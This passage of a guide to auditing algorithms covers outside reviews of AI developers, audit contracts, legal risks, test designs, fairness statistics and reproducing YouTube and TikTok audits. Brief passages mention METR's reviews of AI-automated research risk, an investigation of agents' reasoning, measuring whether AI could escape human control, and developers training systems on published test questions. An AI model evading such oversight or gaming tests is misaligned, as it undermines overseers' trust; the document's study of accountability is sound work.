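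METR had more access for its next review, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

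### Can invited reviewers be independent?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with banks also supports Gyges, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

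Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They acknowledge that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Greenblatt (2026) calls the investigation "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood. OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators asked for it, and no outsider could have read the agents' reasoning without the company's help. METR has also published conclusions that were unwelcome to a company that gave it access.

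In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, sees roles for outside evaluators but wants the evidence itself to be public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so even a fully independent reviewer has to rely on judgement. If the evidence stays confidential, other experts can't test that judgement or develop better standards from it.

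Critics and defenders of these reviews are partly talking about different uses of them. When reviewers criticise a company that could have redacted their report, readers have good reason to believe them. A favourable report produced under the same arrangement deserves less weight, because the company chose what the reviewers saw and could end the relationship. Such reviews are therefore useful for finding problems but can't replace a regulator with legal powers.

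### When the client describes the result

The HireVue audit shows how a client can make a narrow result sound broad. HireVue limited ORCAA's audit to ready-made assessments for early-career hiring. The audit did not examine the company's facial analysis, which critics had objected to most.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. A customer could easily have taken this as a verdict on all of HireVue's products. Readers of the full report could have corrected that impression, but the non-disclosure agreement stopped them from sharing what they read.

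Even if ORCAA did careful work within its scope, it could still have contributed to audit-washing, because the terms of the audit let the client choose the question, hold the report and write the public summary.

### Contract terms

Auditors should settle the terms before they start, because a client who has already seen bad results has little reason to be generous. The council's contract might include these:

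> The auditors may add questions within the agreed scope, and they will choose which records to examine. The council will state in writing that the records are complete, or list what is missing. The auditors will list in their report every request for access that the council or the vendor refused. The council will pay the full fee whatever the auditors find. The auditors may publish their report 30 days after they send the council a draft. The council may point out factual errors, but it may require the removal only of personal data, security details and trade secrets. The auditors will state in the report what kind of material the council removed and whether any finding depends on it. Whenever the council describes the results in public, it will link to the report, and the auditors may publicly correct any description. If the council ends the audit early, the auditors may publish that fact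 and their findings so far.

The second term would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who spent part of their six days working out how the company had selected the transcripts. The sixth would have helped ORCAA. METR has now obtained something close to the fifth from Anthropic, though a veto over publication would make that term worthless.

The fee is harder to deal with. An auditor paid by the client may want to be hired again. Large online platforms, for example, pay for the audits that European law requires. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client. METR avoids payment for this kind of work, which few auditors could afford to do, and it still needs companies to give it access. Birhane and colleagues point out that a government could select and pay the auditors instead. Clients would then no longer choose their auditors,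 but the auditors would depend on the government, which is a problem when the system belongs to a public agency.

Auditors should also keep their drafts, because readers may wonder what changed in a review, and why, after Anthropic commented or new information emerged. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing the test questions is a separate decision, because a developer could train a system to answer them correctly.

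### Outside auditors and the law

Outside auditors can publish without a client's permission, but no contract protects them if a company retaliates. Birhane and colleagues note that such auditors typically have no other legal protection either.

In the United States, the risk of prosecution has fallen since Sandvig and colleagues warned about automated scripts in 2014. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse. In 2020 a federal court ruled that they would not commit a crime under that law by creating fake accounts for their research, even though this would break websites' terms of service. The Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

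A company can still sue for breach of contract or close an auditor's accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising with data volunteers had collected through a browser extension. An auditor who depends on accounts on one platform can lose the whole project if the company closes them.

Before collecting any data, auditors can reduce these risks by getting legal advice for each country involved and a written agreement from their employer, such as a university or newspaper, to defend them. They should collect as little personal data as possible and log every query. Where people have a legal right to their own data, auditors can ask volunteers to request it, as the Uber drivers did.

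In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. An auditor should check whether a developer has made such a promise and whether it covers tests for bias as well as security flaws.

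## Choosing tests and gathering enough data

Auditors with access to a system must still choose a test that suits their question. If the council's auditors want to know whether its tool rejected more than 10% of qualified applicants in 2026, they need records of real decisions, because made-up résumés can't show what happened to real people. But if applicants suspect that the tool marks down foreign names, made-up résumés that differ only in the name are the better test, because real applicants with foreign names may also differ in where they studied and worked.

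### Five test designs

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing real decision records | How outcomes differed among people the system judged | What caused the difference |
| Submitting matched inputs that differ in one trait | Whether changing the trait changes the output | How many real people the system harms |
| Running simulated user accounts | How a platform responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | What real users see |
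| Collecting data that users donate | What happened to those users | What happened to everyone else |
| Reviewing code and documents | Which rules and inputs the developers built in | How much effect they have in use |

Decision records usually fail because they are incomplete, as they were in Barcelona. Often they don't show which of the rejected applicants were qualified.

Matched inputs can isolate a cause. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. They told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and only the pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12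 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names. These results come from one prompt, and an employer's own tool might behave differently.

Matched tests often go wrong because the inputs differ in more than the intended trait. A name can also suggest someone's education, income or citizenship. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names and pronouns, but also in descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested estimated average salaries about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

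They then varied the names and the descriptions separately, using 300 résumés, four models and two recruiter roles. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male names and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything at once and attributed the gap to the name would have been at least partly wrong.

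Simulated accounts let auditors control precisely what a "user" does, but *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that the findings may not hold for real people. The simulated users are often too simple, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) got different results from earlier audits, perhaps because TikTok had changed or because the earlier work contained mistakes. In one case, the simulated users had watched a smaller part of the videos they were supposed to like than of the irrelevant ones.

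*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tries to make such accounts more realistic by basing them on survey data and using a language model to choose their actions. It compares the same invented person under different conditions to cancel out the language model's biases, which works only if those biases are the same across conditions.

Donated data are more realistic, but the donors may not be typical. The drivers who shared their Uber records, for example, may have been unhappier with their pay than other drivers. Auditors should compare donors with whatever they know about all users. Donated data also give auditors little control over what users do. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) explains that many auditors have traditionally excluded real users for this reason. Some recent audits address the lack of control by running randomised experiments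 with volunteers.

Auditors rarely inspect code. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found only one that inspected source code directly. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, have since examined the roughly 615,000 lines that X, formerly Twitter, has published. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back through the code. They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on something X has not released. One is the set of 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or repost counts. The published code sets them all to zero, and X supplies the real values separately.

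The published code shows that X's ranking model receives information about whether an author has a paid blue checkmark, but it doesn't show whether the checkmark raises a post's rank. The 2023 code explicitly boosted paying authors, doubling their scores for people who didn't follow them and quadrupling them for people who did. By 2025 X had removed such boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use could accuse X of something it had stopped doing. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

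Auditors should combine two designs where resources allow, because each design has different weaknesses. The council's auditors could use decision records to look for a gap between groups, then matched résumés to test one explanation for it. If the matched résumés show no effect, the gap may still come from something else, such as a requirement for unbroken employment.

### How much data is enough?

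Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from Group A and 45 of 200 from Group B. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so Group B's impact ratio is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, but a slightly different set of applicants could have put it above.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. Auditors calculate it using the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself can't fall below zero but can rise far above 1. If the tool selects *x* of the *n* people in each group, the standard error of the log ratio is:

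SE = √(1/x_B − 1/n_B + 1/x_A − 1/n_A)

The interval runs from ratio × e^(−1.96 × SE) to ratio × e^(+1.96 × SE). In this example:

SE = √(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.170

The limits are therefore 0.75 × e^(−0.333) ≈ 0.54 and 0.75 × e^(0.333) ≈ 1.05. The tool might be selecting Group B at little more than half the rate of Group A, or at a slightly higher rate. More applicants narrow the interval, but slowly:

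| Applicants per group | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| 5,330 | 0.75 | 0.70 to just under 0.80 |

Even a sample of about 5,300 per group is risky. If the true ratio is 0.75, the measured ratio will be above 0.75 about half the time, and the interval will then include 0.80. The auditors would need about 10,900 per group to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes 0.80.

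Showing that a gap exists at all takes much less data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the difference between two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the total sample is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A)/q + p_B(1 − p_B)/(1 − q)] / (expected gap − tolerated gap)²

Here *p* is each group's selection rate and *q* is the share of the sample that comes from Group A. With groups of equal size, an expected gap of 7.5 points and a tolerated gap of zero, *n* is about 1,070, or about 540 per group. So the auditors need about 20 times as much data to show that the ratio is below 0.80 as to show that the tool selects Group B less often.

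Some measures need larger samples than others. In Singh and colleagues' example, comparing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

Extra data on the larger group narrow the interval only a little. If the tool selected 6,000 of 20,000 people in Group A and still 45 of 200 in Group B, the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.97. More data also can't make up for a sample that doesn't represent the people the audit is about.

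A tool should pass only if the whole interval lies above 0.80. An interval that includes 0.80 is inconclusive. If a fair tool selected 30% of each group, about 360 people per group would be enough for it to pass.

### How pooled results can hide disparities

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford-led study of hiring software made by Pymetrics. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but couldn't veto it.

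Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations.

The paper counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. It tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and it adjusted for the large number of tests. The pooled ratios below follow from the recommendation rates in the paper.

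| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

Every group passes when the positions are pooled, as Pymetrics's own researchers had also found. But 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

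Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the effect with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. These invented figures show the arithmetic:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 400 | 280 of 400 | 1.40 |
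| Finance jobs | 200 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 0.60 |
| **All jobs** | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 | 1.00 |

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. If most of Group B applies for jobs that very few applicants get, its overall selection rate will be low even if both groups have the same selection rate within each job. Auditors should therefore report results for each job as well as the total.

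The study covers one vendor and an unusual kind of test. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were and don't know how employers used the recommendations. Their results would justify investigating particular positions but don't establish that any employer broke the law.

### Rejection by the same tool everywhere

Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to four employers may not get four separate judgements. The researchers also found 42 models that each served positions at more than one company. An applicant to two positions that use the same model gets the same score for both.

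Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the software repeatedly rejected the same people. They compared the share of applicants rejected for every position they applied to with the share expected if each decision were independent. If four positions each reject 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who apply to all four will be rejected every time (0.42⁴). Among people who applied to four positions, the actual figure was 10%. The researchers' own baseline used each position's real rejection rate, and the actual share exceeded it for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, though that is only about 20 of 522 people.

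A shared vendor may not fully explain the repeated rejections, because a weak applicant is likely to fail with several employers even if they all use different methods. The researchers found no excess of repeated rejection in an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, but its designers had tried to make those applicants equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shared software from differences in ability.

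The researchers also ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied only to related positions, applicants needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much overall harm results when employers share an algorithm. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That is a good reply to the claim that shared tools raise unemployment, but it doesn't help someone who is repeatedly rejected because of the same faulty score. To detect such cases, auditors need records that follow one person across employers, which usually only the vendor has.

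### Missing demographic data

Only 40% of the applicants in the Pymetrics data had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues excluded the rest and expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. But people who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

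Auditors can ask applicants for the missing information, explaining why they need it and keeping it away from recruiters. This gives the most reliable data, but it takes time, creates privacy risks and leaves gaps when people decline.

Auditors can also infer race from someone's surname and neighbourhood. This is cheap and needs no new contact with applicants, but it misclassifies some people. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that if auditors count everyone above a chosen probability as Black, the result can depend heavily on the cutoff.

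They could instead count a person with a 60% probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black applicant. But *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) shows that this method is biased whenever the system treats people with the same surname and neighbourhood differently depending on their race. If it treats the Black applicants among them worse, the method blends their results with those of their White neighbours and underestimates the gap.

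The most cautious option is to report the full range of possible answers. Suppose that, besides the 200 people in each group above, there are 100 applicants of unknown group, 30 of whom the tool selected. If all 30 were in Group A and the other 70 in Group B, Group B's selection rate would be 0.43 times Group A's. If the 30 were in Group B and the 70 in Group A, Group B's rate would be 1.47 times Group A's. Calculating this range requires no assumptions about which group each of these applicants belongs to, but the range is too wide to support a verdict.

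Auditors may also want to know whether missing labels would change their advice. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that recommend one of several ways to make a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the demographic labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the reruns also drew different data. Without the second figure, though, a reader would probably attribute ordinary instability to the missing labels.

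### Small groups and many comparisons

Dividing people by several traits at once quickly produces tiny groups. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average about 21 in each. If the tool selects nobody from one of these groups, the formula for the interval fails because it requires dividing by zero.

Many auditors set a minimum group size. Tomar, for example, used 25 people. This avoids unreliable figures but removes the smallest groups from the results, so the report should at least name them. Combining several years or similar jobs gives larger groups but can hide differences, as in the warehouse example. A Bayesian model can improve the estimate for a small group by using data from similar groups, but the result then depends partly on how similar the auditors assume the groups are. If the groups are still too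 small for reliable estimates, auditors can read individual cases or submit matched inputs, which can reveal a fault but don't show its real-world rate.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false finding. If a tool is perfectly fair and auditors make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their threshold fell to about 0.0036, and two of their findings were no longer significant. The correction keeps false alarms rare but misses many real disparities.

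The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the findings below a limit, such as 5%. Auditors rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each one with 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests. They find the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff, then accept that one and all the smaller ones. The p-values here are invented:

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | Finding? |
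|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

There would be four findings without correction and only one with Bonferroni. In the Pymetrics study, correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The other 54 positions may still have adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

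*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that bounds the disparities for many groups at once. It can flag groups that a model serves badly and, unlike a list of significant results, can also certify those the model serves adequately.

Auditors can avoid some of these corrections by choosing a few main comparisons before testing. The council's auditors could limit these comparisons to the three groups named in their criterion and treat anything else they find as a lead to check on new data.

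### When the system is a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Many models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Gao and colleagues set it to zero and treated each answer as fixed, but Keita and colleagues point out that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), between 0% and about 10% of results changed when the researchers repeated the same test. The highest figure was for maths problems, which need long answers.

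A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a difference between its answers for two matched résumés may only reflect this variation. Auditors should send some identical prompts more than once to see how much the answers differ. Keita and colleagues did this on a small scale when comparing the jobs that a model suggested for men and women, because even two lists for the same person might not match.

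*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between runs from the variation between test items. Repeating a prompt reduces only the first kind. Suppose the salary gap between male and female versions has a standard deviation of $2,000 from one résumé to another and $3,000 from one run to another. With *n* résumés and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is:

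SE = √(2,000²/n + 3,000²/(n × k))

Running 100 résumés ten times each gives a standard error of about $221, while running 1,000 résumés once each takes the same number of queries and gives about $114. Auditors should use most of their queries on new résumés and repeat only enough of them to measure the variation between runs. They shouldn't count ten answers about one résumé as ten independent results. Keita and colleagues averaged their results for each candidate first, and Gao and colleagues accounted for their use of each job advertisement for four pairs.

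Measuring the variation itself precisely takes more repeats. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) used 50 runs, which estimates a standard deviation to within about 10%.

The exact text of the prompt can also affect the result. According to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), even a change in spacing can alter the response dramatically. If an employer always uses the same prompt, the auditors should test that one. If recruiters write their own, the auditors should test a sample of real prompts and report how much the result varies among them. Testing several prompts multiplies the number of queries.

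## Publishing the method so that others can repeat the audit

A coding mistake, an unusual setting or bad luck can produce a wrong audit result, and readers can rarely detect the error from the result alone. Auditors should therefore publish enough for others to check their work. There are three kinds of check, and each needs different material. The table shows how they apply to the council's applicant-scoring tool.

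| Check | Question | What the auditors must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Do the same records and code give the same rejection rates? | Data, code, software versions and rules for excluding records |
| Replication | Does the same method give a similar result on new applications? | The full procedure, including settings and how someone judged who was qualified |
| Checking the reasoning | Do the results justify the verdict? | Criteria, all results, the counts behind each percentage and the steps from results to verdict |

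An audit can be reproduced successfully and still be unsound, because rerunning faulty code repeats the fault. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong either, since the system may have changed. The third check often takes the least work. ProPublica's release of its COMPAS data let critics question its choice of measure as well as its arithmetic, whereas the DNA-software reports left out figures that outsiders needed.

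### The repeated YouTube audits

In 2019 Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra used automated accounts to test whether watching conspiracy videos led YouTube to offer more of them. A team from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia repeated part of their audit in March 2021 and reported the results in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021). The team expected better results because YouTube had promised in the meantime to reduce misinformation.

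The researchers who repeated the audit could reuse the topics, search queries and starting videos because Hussein's team had published them. Each of their bots watched 40 videos promoting one conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes each, and searched YouTube after every second video. They ran ten bots per topic because even identical bots shared only about 70% of their recommendations.

The researchers labelled each video +1 if it promoted the conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. They also relabelled the original team's starting videos. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.69 with the original labels and 0.82 with one another. Part of any difference between the two audits could therefore come from the labelling.

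The score for recommendations is the average label. The score for search results gives more weight to videos near the top of the page. With *n* results, the video in position *r* has label *x*ᵣ and weight *n* − *r* + 1:

Score = Σ *x*ᵣ(*n* − *r* + 1) / [*n*(*n* + 1)/2]

If the first of three results promotes the theory, the second is neutral and the third debunks it, the score is (3 + 0 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.33. The reverse order would score −0.33. These are the scores from the two audits, with statistically significant changes in bold:

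| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | **−0.32** |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | **−0.63** | −0.28 | **0.00** |
| **All topics** | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Neither average changed significantly, but recommendations about the moon landing clearly improved and those about vaccines clearly worsened.

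The vaccine score is also easy to misread. It rose mainly because videos debunking misinformation fell from 29% to 9% of recommendations, while videos promoting it rose from 1% to 8%. Readers can see this only because Tomlein and colleagues published the percentages as well as the score.

They found several signs that the videos on YouTube had changed. COVID-19 had produced new videos about vaccines, one conspiracy channel had become more active on the topic of a flat earth, and Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. YouTube may have changed its algorithm too, but the scores can't separate the two causes.

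The audits also differed in ways that could affect the comparison. Tomlein and colleagues measured recommendations after nearly 40 promoting videos, while the 2019 figures came from the last 10 of 20. Watching more conspiracy videos could by itself worsen the recommendations. The 2021 team also used different software and reused accounts after clearing their history, while the original team created 150 new ones.

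A later journal article, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), covers the same 2021 experiment and shows why results are worth trying to reproduce even when nobody doubts the data. Three improvements in search results on particular topics, reported as statistically significant in the first paper, were no longer significant in the 2022 article. Some of the p-values in the first paper were very close to its threshold of 0.01, including one of 0.0097, so a small change in the analysis could have made those results non-significant.

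### What was missing from the TikTok audits

KInIT researchers had more trouble with TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes about nine person-months of work to repeat earlier audits. One team had published its code without a description of the database, which the researchers had to reconstruct. Another team's link to its code didn't work. The papers left out settings such as how long the bots watched each video, and some descriptions contradicted the code.

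TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, so the old bots would have needed new instructions. TikTok's web pages changed structure several times during the study. One earlier audit had given its bots an interest in a sports event held that year, a topic that no longer made sense a few years later.

The earlier audits found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations most, but in the 2025 audit, watching videos mattered more. The researchers used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their bots. The watch histories matched the bots' actual activity almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Records for ordinary accounts that used the website had the same gaps, but records for those that used the app did not. TikTok may therefore have ignored the bots' follows. If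 so, the new result is weak evidence of how much following matters to people on their phones.

The choice of measure also affected the findings. When the researchers compared accounts in different countries by the share of hashtags their videos had in common, most were far less alike than accounts in the same country. When they counted any two videos with a matching hashtag as similar, similarity was about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within the United States. If auditors publish the hashtags, readers can calculate both measures.

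In the headline comparison, accounts that behaved identically had feeds about 35% alike in the earlier audit and 10% alike in 2025, which the researchers interpret as greater variety. But elsewhere they report that another set of US accounts that behaved identically had feeds 25% to 38% alike, so the fall may be much smaller.

KInIT has since developed software for running such audits on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. KInIT's *AI Auditology D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the software and refers readers to published code and datasets. Shared software should make audits easier to repeat, but a bug in it would affect every audit that used it.

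### Session length and account settings

Some researchers have concluded that YouTube favours mainstream videos, and others that it steers people towards niche and extreme ones. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, argue that auditors' methods cause some of these contradictions. They ran pairs of bots at the same time, changing only one setting between the two. Each bot watched 32 videos to build a history, watched a "seed" video, and then followed recommendations for ten steps.

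| Comparison | Average views of recommended videos | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| First step / tenth step | 13.7 million / 6.0 million | Yes |
| History cleared / history kept | 12.3 million / 8.5 million | Yes |
| Logged in / browser cookies only | 9.2 million / 7.7 million | No |
| Watched 100% / 50% of each video | 7.7 million / 7.8 million | No |

Auditors need to publish the session length because it can change what they report. Two auditors could describe the same YouTube sessions accurately and still reach different findings: one who stopped after one step could report that YouTube recommends very popular videos, while one who continued for ten steps could report that it leads people towards less popular ones.

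The seed video, the last one the bot watched, also influenced the popularity of the recommendations more than the 32 videos before it did. Auditors who publish a bot's viewing history without the seed video leave out the most important part.

The settings that made no significant difference still belong in the report. Chandio and colleagues had only four sets of recommendations per setting in each watch-time comparison, so they could have missed a sizeable effect. For the comparison between watching 50% and 25% of each video, the confidence interval ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views. On TikTok, the KInIT researchers found that watching videos four times strengthened personalisation considerably.

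### A reporting list

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by keeping a record as they work. The entries below are for the council's invented audit.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Version 3.2, clerical jobs, everyone who started an application in 2026. Privacy and final job offers are excluded. |
| Criteria and date fixed | The tool may mark no more than 10% of qualified people as unsuitable. Fixed on 11 January 2027. |
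| Changes to criteria | On 3 March we dropped the separate limit for disabled people, because most applicants had left the question blank. We had not yet seen any results. |
| System version and test dates | The vendor confirmed that version 3.2 ran throughout our tests, from 1 February to 12 March 2027. |
| Inputs | 600 pairs of résumés, the templates, and the program that assigned the names. |
| Account settings | A new applicant account for each résumé, in English, on the council's public website, with no earlier applications. |
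| Code | All scripts, the versions of the software they need, and a description of the database. |
| Data | Test résumés and scores are public. Approved researchers can analyse the real applications on a secure server. |
| Failed tests | 14 submissions timed out. We abandoned a test of scanned résumés because the website rejected them. |
| Funding | The council paid a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings. |
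| Access and redactions | The vendor refused access to the model's weights. The council removed two applicants' names, and no finding depends on them. |

Auditors can deposit their criteria in a public registry before testing, which gives the document an independent timestamp. A date they add to the report afterwards proves little about when they set the criteria.

Failed tests matter because they may not happen at random. TikTok banned five of the KInIT bots towards the end of the audit and another 15 after it. If a platform mostly bans bots that watch extreme videos, the surviving accounts will make its recommendations look milder than they are.

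### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar list for evaluations of AI models. An audit card can be a separate document or part of an existing report. It covers six features of the evaluation, and for each, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations.

The researchers based the card on 25 earlier papers and compared it with 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. They scored each report on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

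| Feature | What the card should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose, and what would make the results out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors | 0.15 |
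| Review | Who checked the work and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports specified the auditors' access and resources. Three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose people, and even these mostly discussed people hired for comparison with the model rather than the auditors. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication. None stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model or a new use for it, so a reader can't tell whether a report from last year still applies.

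Thirteen of the 20 documents were developers' own papers or model cards, which are not independent audits. The other seven, by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes, all scored zero on integrity, even though outside evaluators have more reason to explain who invited them and on what terms.

The scores measure what a report discloses, not the quality of the evaluation. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had checked it and explaining why. The sample ends in February 2025, and some evaluators have disclosed more since then. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, for example, describe the company's redaction rights.

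Rules give auditors little reason to fill the gaps in their reports. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and only two required or recommended reporting the access and resources auditors had. The researchers acknowledge that audit cards would add to the work of small teams and that readers couldn't easily verify what the auditors wrote. But auditors who keep notes can complete most of a card quickly, and a false statement about funding is easier to challenge than an omission.

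### Personal data and trade secrets

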